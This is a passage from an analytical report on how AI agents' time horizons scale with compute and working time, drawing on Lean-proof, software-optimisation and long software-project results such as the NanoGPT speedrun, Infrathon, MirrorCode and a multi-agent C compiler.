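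However, no one has measured β for Lean proofs, and human difficulty seems to be a weak guide to difficulty for provers. At its lightest setting, *Seed-Prover* solved an IMO problem rated 15 on a scale of difficulty for contestants, but it listed a problem rated only 5 among the harder ones it solved at a heavier setting. If β were 0.25, the same gains would imply elasticities of 0.22 to 0.68, but a slope that shallow would make any time horizon unreliable.

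Competition time limits cannot fill the gap. Putnam contestants have six hours for 12 problems, an average of half an hour each, so the benchmark provides little evidence about tasks of different lengths. Contestants also write their proofs in ordinary language, and translating those proofs into Lean can take much longer.

Claiming an exponential disadvantage is stronger than claiming a low elasticity, because it means that the elasticity keeps falling as tasks get longer. AlphaProof's success rate rose in a straight line over 18 doublings, which is compatible with either pattern. The disadvantage is also relative to people, whose progress on hard problems may slow just as much.

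The lf-lean project provides the most direct evidence for both sides. Agents had exponential losses when they attempted many dependencies at once, and they failed on six statements that took a person an average of 2.5 hours. Once they could reuse verified pieces, they completed nearly everything else. Greenblatt's expectation therefore seems most plausible for proofs whose intermediate steps nobody knows, and least plausible for formalising arguments that already come in small parts.

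Testing this properly would require timing mathematicians on Lean proofs of very different lengths, then running one model on the same proofs at several compute budgets. Giving the model the main lemmas in half of the runs would show how much of the compute goes into finding a plan for the proof.

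## Software optimisation: evidence from timed comparisons

Software optimisation is the other kind of work in which Greenblatt suspected an exponential disadvantage. An agent starts with working code and tries to improve a score, such as the program's running time, measuring it after every change. Unlike a Lean proof, which is finished when the checker accepts it, this work has no natural end, because a programmer can nearly always make a program a little faster.

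### Reading a horizon off human progress

A task such as "make this program faster" has no fixed length in human working time, since a person could stop after an hour or carry on for a year. For the optimisation tasks that METR took from its RE-Bench benchmark, Kwa and colleagues fixed the length at eight hours and used human scores to set a target for success. This makes the tasks usable in METR's logistic fit, but an agent that narrowly misses the target counts the same as one that achieves nothing.

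The other way is to record how people's scores improve over time and find how long they take to match the agent's score, as in the earlier model of optimisation. If both scores are medians, this time is close to the usual 50% horizon, because half of the agent's runs do at least as well as a typical person does in that time.

Suppose an agent with a $10 budget reduces a program's running time by 16%, and each doubling of the budget adds two percentage points to that reduction. A person needs eight hours to achieve the same 16% reduction. The agent's horizon at larger budgets depends on how quickly the person reduces the running time further after those eight hours.

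| Agent's budget | Time saved | Horizon if the person gains 2 points per doubling of time | Horizon if the person gains 6 points per doubling | Horizon if the person gains 2 points per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 16% | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| $20 | 18% | 16 hours | 10 hours | 9 hours |
| $40 | 20% | 32 hours | 13 hours | 10 hours |
| $80 | 22% | 64 hours | 16 hours | 11 hours |
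| Elasticity | – | 1 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The agent does exactly the same thing in all three cases, so the differences in elasticity come entirely from the person.

### What a 1% speed-up costs people

The best-documented curve of human progress comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Two of the most active contributors described how long their records had taken, and an AI model estimated the effort behind the others. Since early 2025, each 1% cut seems to have taken about 16 hours of work. This figure stayed about the same while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, so each hour of work cut the training time by a nearly constant percentage.

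METR gave six models up to five days and $10,000 each to improve on the record from March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, cutting the time by about 1.5% and 1%. At 16 hours per 1%, those results correspond to horizons of roughly 24 and 16 hours. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to improve on the record, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran their programs to average out lucky timings.

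The newer models' gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, while people progressed steadily over time. The models' time horizons therefore grew only logarithmically with spending, which fits Greenblatt's expectation better than anything in the Lean results does. But this holds only over a narrow range of improvement, and people's progress would probably slow over a wider one.

The figure of 16 hours is rough, because it leaves out research that contributors borrowed from published papers and about 500 further hours that one contributor spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas. If a 1% cut takes 64 hours instead, every horizon becomes four times longer, but the elasticities stay the same. GPU time for experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, which is a larger problem for measuring returns to inference. An agent that tested ideas more cheaply could have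 reached the same result for much less money.

Greenblatt reports a similar figure for a different task in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Greenblatt asked AI agents to improve something in AI research that was already well optimised, and tentatively judged that they made as much progress as a strong professional would in somewhere between a few days and a bit over a week. This is one researcher's estimate for an unnamed task, but it is strikingly little progress compared with the months of useful work that Greenblatt's agents completed on large software projects built from scratch.

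### RE-Bench and its successors

METR made the first careful comparison of this kind in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks that included writing a faster GPU kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics chip) and speeding up a script for fine-tuning a language model. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and ran AI agents on the same tasks and hardware.

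When agents and experts each had two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents' horizon was therefore above two hours with a two-hour budget and slightly below eight hours with an eight-hour budget. It grew by less than a factor of four when working time quadrupled, so its elasticity with respect to working time was below 1.

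METR based the experts' 32-hour score on the best of four eight-hour attempts by different people, and agents also divided their longer budgets into separate attempts. The experts' lead at 32 hours therefore came partly from variation between people, since a group of four is likely to include someone with the right idea, while repeated runs of one model vary less. RE-Bench does not show how much further a single expert would have got by continuing past eight hours.

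The models of 2024 are out of date, and METR now uses harder optimisation tasks. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five tasks, including Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the public contest. In its review of Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, METR (2026) called the model "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Its main evidence was information from Anthropic and Mythos's result on the same speedrun. Better models have clearly raised the scores, but comparing two models does not show how either one's score grows with compute.

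### Infrathon: kernels, components and whole systems

The most informative recent data on long runs come from *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Its 25 tasks involve software for training and running AI models, and they fall into three levels. Eleven "operator" tasks each involve a single computation or data transfer, often one GPU kernel. Five "module" tasks each involve a component with several interacting parts. Nine "system" tasks each involve a complete process for training a model or serving it to users.

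Six models each tried every task once, for a total of 150 runs. Operator tasks had a 12-hour limit and the others had 24 hours. Agents could test their work on public cases and submit versions to hidden tests, and each run was scored on its best version that passed. If an agent tried to finish early, the software prompted it to continue.

Hu and colleagues measured the fraction of the time limit that each run took to reach 90% of its own final score. Multiplying the median fractions by the limits gives the times in hours.

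| Level | Share of limit needed to reach 90% | Time | Best of four short runs, relative to one long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | 24.6% | 3.0 hours | 102.6% |
| Module | 11.5% | 2.8 hours | 96.9% |
| System | 40.8% | 9.8 hours | 77.3% |

Operator and module tasks differ by a factor of two in the first column of figures but took nearly the same number of hours. Whole-system tasks took more than three times as long. A three-hour evaluation would capture most of what a typical agent can do with a kernel but miss much of what it can do with a training pipeline.

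The last column comes from a separate experiment on six of the tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hu and colleagues compared one full-length run with the best of four runs a quarter as long, so the total GPU-hours were equal. The short runs lasted three hours on operator tasks, about as long as a typical agent needed to reach 90% of its final score. They lasted six hours on system tasks, where a typical agent needed 9.8 hours to reach 90%. System tasks also require an agent to find bottlenecks one after another, because removing one often exposes the next, and each new run has to start that work again.

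Astra did better with one long run on all six kernel tasks, while Claude did better with short runs on both operator tasks and one module task. Because there were only two tasks at each level, the 102.6% for operators is best read as a tie. The result for systems is firmer, because the long run did better in all four comparisons.

Flat stretches in a run were often temporary. In 51 of the 150 runs, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of its time limit without one, although the improvement was above 1% in only 29 of them. On a task to compress the working memory of a video model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Flash stayed at 6.05 for nearly seven hours and then reached 8.58. In their second half, 135 runs improved. The median gain was about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%.

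Extra time also helped some models more than others. Astra led the overall ranking a quarter of the way through, but Claude had overtaken it by halfway and finished first on 17 of the 25 tasks.

These curves can't be converted into time horizons because nobody timed people on the tasks. An operator run typically took about four times as long to reach its final score as to reach 90% of it. That is a linear return only if an expert would also need four times as long. Each run is also measured only against its own final score, so a run can reach 90% early because it gets stuck.

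Other work on kernels and program search has the same gap. Many earlier kernel benchmarks were not designed for 12-hour runs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly modifies the best programs it has found, has improved data-centre scheduling and the software that trains models, but estimating an elasticity from such results would require a human curve for comparison.

### Up to nine days on one training recipe

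There are longer runs for another version of the NanoGPT contest, which counts the training steps a model needs instead of the seconds. Entrants may change only the optimiser (the rule that updates the model's weights), the schedules and similar settings. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes 153 runs by 18 AI models, each with eight GPUs and no internet access. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600.

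Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's result after 24 hours and at the end of its best run. The table below converts the seven best results into steps saved. The last column gives the elasticity of steps saved with respect to time, from the 24-hour mark to the end of the run.

| Model | Saved after 24 hours | Length of run | Saved by the end | Elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
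| Claude Fable 5 | 280 | 8.7 days | 564 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 2.9 days | 370 | 0.39 |
| Kimi K3 (Prime Agent) | 165 | 3.6 days | 360 | 0.61 |
| Kimi K3 (Kimi Code) | 155 | 5.1 days | 316 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 110 | 3.0 days | 272 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 6.1 days | 248 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 190 | 3.4 days | 232 | 0.16 |

If every step saved took a person the same amount of work, these would also be elasticities of the time horizon. Most are between 0.3 and 0.6, so doubling the horizon would take about three to ten times as long. If later steps are harder for people to save, as seems likely, the true elasticities are higher. Prime Intellect did not time the people who set the record, so we don't know how much higher.

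The individual figures are noisy, because two runs of the same model typically ended the first day about 54 steps apart. If Opus 4.8 had saved 54 more steps by then and reached the same final result, its elasticity would be 0.46 instead of 0.82. The elasticities are also biased downward by the way runs were selected. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the best one after about a day, so the first-day figures include some luck, which makes later progress look slower.

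Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, which would have been hard to predict from earlier experiments. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports a two-week trial in which agents carried out about 10,000 training runs using some 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. In under three days on NanoGPT-Bench, another benchmark based on the speedrun contest, agents recovered less than a tenth of the progress humans had made in five months. The three experiments used different starting points and models, so comparing them does not measure returns to compute. The comparison does show that estimates of an agent's limit on these tasks can quickly go out of date.

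### People working with agents

METR's latest timed comparison, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), is a pilot study of human-AI teams from November. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Teams with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what teams with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

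METR compared the two progress curves by how long each team took to reach a given result, which is also how a horizon is read off. But both teams had AI help, so the pilot does not give a horizon for either model alone. It also does not measure returns to inference compute, because METR counted the hours people spent actively working, not the tokens their models used. Returns may also diminish more slowly for a team than for an agent alone, because the person can suggest a new direction when the model stops producing new ideas.

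### Physical limits, missing ideas and wasted search

An agent's progress can slow because the program is near the fastest speed the hardware allows. Nobody else could make the program much faster either, so the human curve also flattens and small improvements correspond to a lot of human time, as in the first horizon column of the worked example. An agent that reaches the limit has no finite horizon on that task, because a person would never overtake it.

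The other two causes do matter for the comparison with people. An agent may run out of promising ideas sooner than a person would, or it may have good ideas but waste compute testing them.

In the NanoGPT contest, twenty-five successive changes took the record from 180.8 seconds to 132.2, and only one of them cut the time by more than 3%. By October 2026 the record stood at 39.9 seconds. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, then cut it to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints based on short sequences of words. Earlier contributors, human and AI, had been far from any limit on speed, so physical limits explain little of what happened in the contest.

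The same result shows a problem with estimating time horizons from a smooth curve of human progress. At 16 hours per 1% cut, Brunborg's improvement would count as about 2,800 hours of work, more than the roughly 1,650 hours estimated for the contest's first 82 records combined. When progress depends on occasional large ideas, the average time per 1% cut greatly overstates how long a breakthrough takes and can't be used to predict when one will come.

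In Infrathon, some models clearly plateaued below what the hardware could do. On one kernel task, GLM 5.3 Flash took 1,715 actions and reached 118 trillion operations per second, while Qwen took about half as many actions and reached 296 trillion on the same type of hardware.

Examples of wasted search are easy to find in the run records. Qwen compared 20 versions of a kernel before noticing that every test had used the same stored copy. GLM changed one function but timed a different function with the same name. Agents also stopped too soon. After GLM declared one task complete, the prompt to continue led to a further 25% improvement. In Greenblatt's trial, agents spent much of their time waiting for runs to finish.

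How carefully models test their ideas seems to account for much of the gap between them. Prime Intellect found that almost all the models came across the same winning ideas. Weaker models rejected ideas after a single noisy test, or blamed an idea when their own code had crashed. Stronger models repeated borderline tests, removed changes that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. GPT-5.6 Sol ran 963 experiments and saved 248 steps, while Fable 5 ran 811 and saved 564.

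This is a change from 2025, when *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* reported that models struggled to reimplement improvements people had already made to NanoGPT, even when given detailed descriptions of them. The best current models can both suggest known techniques and implement them, so the more important limit is now coming up with new ideas.

Several results suggest such a limit. None of Prime Intellect's 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Greenblatt's agents were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. In METR's speedrun test, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the training program, most of them different combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer thought that roughly 70% of the ideas from the two best models were good enough to accept, but that most were not very novel.

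People also spend most of their time on ideas that fail. One contributor explored for about 20 hours before finding a change that saved 0.7%. But the two contributors METR interviewed chose their experiments much more selectively than the agents did. Each had spent only $3,000–4,000 on GPU time across all their records, less than half of what a single agent run could cost.

Agents sometimes find better methods than the published ones. On Infrathon's video-memory task, Claude Opus 5.5 compressed the data by a factor of 19.9 on average, compared with 6.8 for the researchers' published method, and the resulting video was closer to the original. It combined two standard techniques, principal component analysis and entropy coding, in a way the published method had not. Applying a known technique to a new problem can evidently produce large gains when the existing solution has had little attention,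 unlike the NanoGPT recipe, which had already been through dozens of rounds of improvement.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) uses this difference to predict that if agents can find only some of the possible improvements, they will advance quickly at first and then run into steeply diminishing returns, at which point spending on people becomes the better choice. A more capable model brings another one-time jump. If so, an agent's horizon would depend on whether similar agents had already worked on the code. METR's agents started from the March 2026 record, which already contained some AI-made improvements, and this may be one reason they found so little to add.

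## Case reports of very long, easily checked software projects

A few software projects from 2026 seem to contradict the poor returns on optimisation and Lean proofs. Their results were also easy to check, yet agents did work that would take a human weeks or months, in some cases at a small fraction of the human cost. The best documented projects are in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR in which agents recreate existing programs, and *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. Greenblatt described two more in the Redwood Research post that also covered the optimisation trial.

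| Project | Spending | Estimated human time | Human help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gotree, a MirrorCode program | $251 | 2–17 weeks | None during the run, but the agent had tests and a working copy of the original |
| C compiler | just under $20,000 | none given by Carlini | Tests, build scripts and a reference compiler, some added along the way |
| Greenblatt's two projects | not published | 3–12 months of useful work | 1–2 hours of written guidance, then reminders |

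### Rebuilding programs without the source code

In MirrorCode, an agent gets a program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation and some example tests. Without internet access, it must write a new program that produces exactly the same output, and it can run the example tests any number of times. Epoch AI holds back about a third of the tests, so a program that only stores the expected answers will fail. The 25 target programs range from small Unix tools to interpreters for whole languages. Each has hundreds or thousands of tests, and an attempt counts as a solution only if it passes all of them.

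Many coding benchmarks cap spending at between $1 and $10 per task. The first MirrorCode experiments had no time limit, and for all but the largest programs they allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt, ten times the biggest budget in AISI's experiments. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours. At the $120 an hour that Ord used for an engineer, 2–17 weeks of work would cost between $9,600 and $81,600, so the agent's run cost between 0.3% and 2.6% as much as the human work. Redwood's median for successful runs on METR's much shorter tasks was about 3%. If agents can do jobs lasting weeks for the same share of human cost as jobs lasting hours, that looks much more like the near-linear regime than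 an exponential disadvantage.

Under the benchmark's rule, though, gotree is unsolved, because the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on an obscure command for editing dates. Most users would not care about that failure, so whether a program counts as solved can depend heavily on the standard. The MirrorCode paper, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, reports that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that passed over 99% of tests. Ten of the 25 are in the "small" group, so at least seven of the 17 were larger. Agents struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email.

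Those totals count a program as solved if any run by any model succeeded. Individual models did less well. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that at the launch in June 2026, the solve rate was 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. The Decoder also reports that no model solved any "large" program, but the paper, as Clark quotes it, says Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. Perhaps pkl, like gotree, was a near miss that the paper counted as a success.

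Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Higher spending does not consistently explain the improvement, since GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks but Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

The models may have seen the original programs in training, since the code is public. Epoch AI tested for this and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they did seem to remember. Memorisation is therefore probably not the main reason for the successes, but Epoch AI could not rule out that it helped.

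### A compiler written by 16 agents

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In early 2026, Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the C language, aiming to compile Linux with it. Over two weeks they used about 2.1 billion tokens and produced 100,000 lines of code. Each agent claimed a problem by writing a small file, so that the others would not work on the same one. It then fixed the problem, merged the result into the shared code and started a fresh session on something else. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites. According to Carlini, it could build a working Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for three families of processor.

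Claude wrote all the code, but Carlini put a great deal of work into the tests. He found good test suites, wrote build scripts for other software, watched for the agents' mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes.

Carlini also had to step in when the agents reached the kernel. Until then, each agent could work on a different one of hundreds of failing tests. Compiling the kernel was a single job, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, a mature free compiler, and only a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, and compiling some of those with GCC narrowed it down further. The agents could then work on separate bugs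 again, but a person had worked out how to divide the hardest part of the job, and the method required a finished compiler to compare against.

There is no proper estimate of how long a person would have taken. Regehr (2026), whose research group builds tools for testing compilers, guessed in *Claude C compiler* that many programmers could not write a compiler this capable in six months. Regehr also quoted a programmer who expected to spend two weeks on software for reading C code and was still fixing bugs a year later. If six months is about right, the human cost would be around $120,000 and the cost ratio about 17%, well above gotree's.

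The compiler has serious faults. Carlini acknowledged that it relied on GCC for part of Linux's start-up code, that its own assembler and linker were buggy, and that its programs ran more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisation turned off. In an outside test, *CCC vs GCC* (2026), it compiled all 2,844 C files in the kernel without an error, but linking them into a working kernel failed with about 40,000 errors. It also compiled the database SQLite, which gave correct answers but took 2 hours 6 minutes on a benchmark that the unoptimised GCC version finished in 10 seconds. A single query accounted for about 98% of that time, and the rest of the benchmark ran roughly nine times slower than with GCC. Another outside test, *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), found that the compiler fails to reject many invalid programs.

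Some specialists were still impressed. Willison (2026) relays a broadly favourable review by Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project.

Regehr's own experiment gives the best evidence of how much further work could have improved the compiler. An earlier test with two of the group's tools for generating random C programs had found that the compiler silently produced wrong results for 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr looked for more such failures, cut each one down to a few lines and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex to fix the cause. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each tool turned up no further errors. The only guidance Codex needed was the failing examples and good compilers to compare against. The bugs had survived because nothing in the original project tested for them.

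### Tests that make mistakes repairable

Greenblatt's two projects were larger still. Each would have taken 3–30 person-years, and Greenblatt judged that the agents completed 3–12 months of useful work. In one, the software matched or nearly matched a commercial product in some respects but fell short in others, and it had bugs and missing features. The other looked likely to end up impressive but mostly worse than the best free software of its kind. Code quality was low in both. The agents often prioritized poorly or decided too early that they had finished, and Greenblatt had to remind them to keep going.

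Even in the most favourable case, the agents made 12 months of progress on a three-year project, which is only a third of the work. This progress is valuable, but a time horizon measures the length of tasks that agents can complete, and partial progress on a longer project is not equivalent to completing a 12-month task.

Greenblatt attributes the results to how agents can work on such projects. An agent writes a set of tests, then can keep improving its program against them indefinitely. A bad decision shows up as a failed test or a lower score, and the agent can correct it later. To guard against bad tests, several agents can write separate sets, or one agent can keep improving the tests. In the earlier model of error recovery, this amounts to repairing nearly all errors before they do lasting damage, so the horizon can become very long. The method works if good tests are fairly easy to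 write and take little compute to run, and if the agent can improve the program in small steps.

Easy checking also helps developers train models on this kind of work. But Greenblatt compares tasks that agents can check themselves, tasks that only the developer can check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check, and sees a much larger difference between the first two kinds than between the last two.

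Repair has a limit, however, because a fix can break something else. Suppose each fix introduces q new faults on average. Removing one fault for good then takes

1 / (1 − q)

fixes, including those for the faults that earlier fixes caused. That is two fixes if q is 0.5 and ten if q is 0.9. As long as q stays constant, twice as many faults take twice as much work, so returns are linear. But q may well rise as a program grows and its parts depend on one another more. Once q reaches 1, the agent makes no net progress however much it spends. The C compiler may have been close to this point. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the remaining faults, but new features and fixes frequently broke parts that had worked, and Carlini concluded that the compiler had "nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities".

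### A horizon 20 times longer

In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas was about 20 times longer than on METR's task suite, and thought a factor of well over 100 was plausible. Greenblatt had previously expected a factor of about four. For public models on 1 March, Greenblatt estimated a horizon of between a month and several years on these easily checked tasks, assuming a good scaffold and a budget for tokens and experiments equal to what a person would cost.

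The two estimates are roughly consistent. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Twenty times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks. But METR's interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the longer horizon could be anywhere from under three working weeks to about eight months, even if the factor of 20 is exact.

Greenblatt attributed most of the difference to the kind of task and a smaller part to better scaffolding. A METR employee made a related point in a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, writing that MirrorCode had turned out to be less representative of the tasks in METR's existing suite. Agents had also partly mastered it before it was finished.

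Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon on these tasks to reach years or decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon to be more like hours or days. If an agent's 50% horizon is one working year and its 90% horizon is one working day, the slope β is only about 0.28, compared with roughly 0.6 on METR's software tasks. With a slope that shallow, adding a few unusually easy or hard projects to the sample could change the horizon estimate severalfold.

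The estimate excludes work that requires ideas that aren't already public. An agent can't reach a clever idea by fixing one failed test after another, and Greenblatt's optimisation trial, where good ideas were the main obstacle, produced far less progress. Some ordinary software is also hard to build in small steps, including programs that rely on sophisticated algorithms or many processes running at once. The 20-fold figure doesn't contradict Greenblatt's expectation of poor returns on optimisation, because although both kinds of work are easy to check, passing one more test usually brings a MirrorCode program closer to completion, while a small gain in speed may not lead to larger ones.

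### Long projects or many short ones?

The main objection in the discussion of Greenblatt's post was that these projects are long only in total. One reader proposed asking how long each person would need to stay on a project if an unlimited supply of people could take turns. When rebuilding a program, a newcomer might do something useful in a few days by picking a failing test, running the original to see what should happen, writing the missing piece and checking that everything else still works. A large team working this way would eventually finish, but it would make many mistakes where there were no tests and leave code that was hard to maintain. AI-built software has much the same faults. The reader suggested that, by this measure, the agents' horizon might be a few days or a week instead of months or a year.

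The compiler project supports this objection. Sixteen agents made good progress when the work came in separate pieces, stalled when it did not, and resumed once Carlini found a way to divide it. lf-lean showed the same pattern in formal proofs. A reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) similarly argued that most MirrorCode programs are collections of standard functions that an agent can write one at a time.

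The objection is weaker against MirrorCode than against the compiler, because nobody divides the work for the agent. The agent cannot see how the original program is organised and has to design the whole program itself. But it gets a list of tests, from which it can tell which pieces are missing.

Greenblatt broadly agreed with the objection but questioned the unlimited supply of people. The 20-fold estimate assumed that the AI would cost between 1% and 100% as much as a person, so the human team should have a limit too. Under a stricter definition that Greenblatt suggested, an AI has a one-week horizon if it has an even chance of matching a team whose members are each replaced after a week, with total labour capped at about 100 times what the task would normally take. Greenblatt thought it reasonably likely that current horizons would be only a few days by this definition.

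Greenblatt added that an AI with a one-week horizon under the stricter definition might speed up AI research considerably, whereas a one-week horizon in the usual sense would matter much less. AI models may also become better than people at work that constantly passes from one worker to another, because they absorb written notes quickly. The reader replied that for tasks like these, dividing the work might not slow a human team down much either. Neither had data from people working in relays, so how much dividing the work would slow them down is unknown.

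Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that time horizons will remain meaningful for projects that take several weeks. Splitting an hour of debugging between several people is nearly impossible, but a team can often finish a month-long project faster than one person, and a project lasting years almost always has to be divided. If all long projects could be divided into short tasks, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project into parts that people could do without knowing anything about the rest might itself take two months.

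The disagreement affects what these projects imply about returns to compute. If a project consists of many pieces that each take an agent a similar amount of compute, returns are linear, as in the half-life model with frequent checks, even if more compute barely lengthens the agent's horizon on any single piece. An operator could then use more compute to build a much larger program, but not to solve one indivisible problem that takes a person six months.

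### Why the cases do not give an elasticity

Failed projects rarely become case reports, because someone who spends $20,000 on agents and gets nothing usable has little reason to write about it. People also often choose projects they expect to suit AI. Carlini's account is less selective than most because it includes attempts at the same project by earlier versions of Claude. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler still couldn't compile any large real program. MirrorCode is less selective still, since it reports the failures on a fixed set of programs, but that set includes only software whose output a computer can compare exactly with the original's.

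The human times are guesses. No one timed an engineer rebuilding gotree. The top of Epoch AI's range is 8.5 times the bottom, and Greenblatt's range for the size of the two projects spans a factor of ten.

Comparing projects with different costs gives only a loose estimate of how project length grows with spending. The compiler cost about 80 times as much as gotree. If it represents six months of human work and gotree represents 2–17 weeks, the compiler was between 1.5 and 13 times as long, which implies an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.6. That range includes both poor and fairly good returns. The comparison also mixes different models, scaffolds and standards of success and, like AISI's plot of the cheapest successes, leaves out failed attempts.

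MirrorCode has been run with two token budgets, but they do not provide a slope either. Epoch AI now allows 10 billion tokens per attempt for its public leaderboard, at least ten times the original budget for small and medium programs. It also dropped the small programs, cut the number of programming languages and added a seven-day limit that would have stopped the 19-day run. Epoch AI warns against comparing the two sets of scores directly. It could instead score the existing runs at a series of lower token caps, as METR and AISI did with theirs. To turn those scores into time horizons, someone would still have to time engineers on at least some of the programs.
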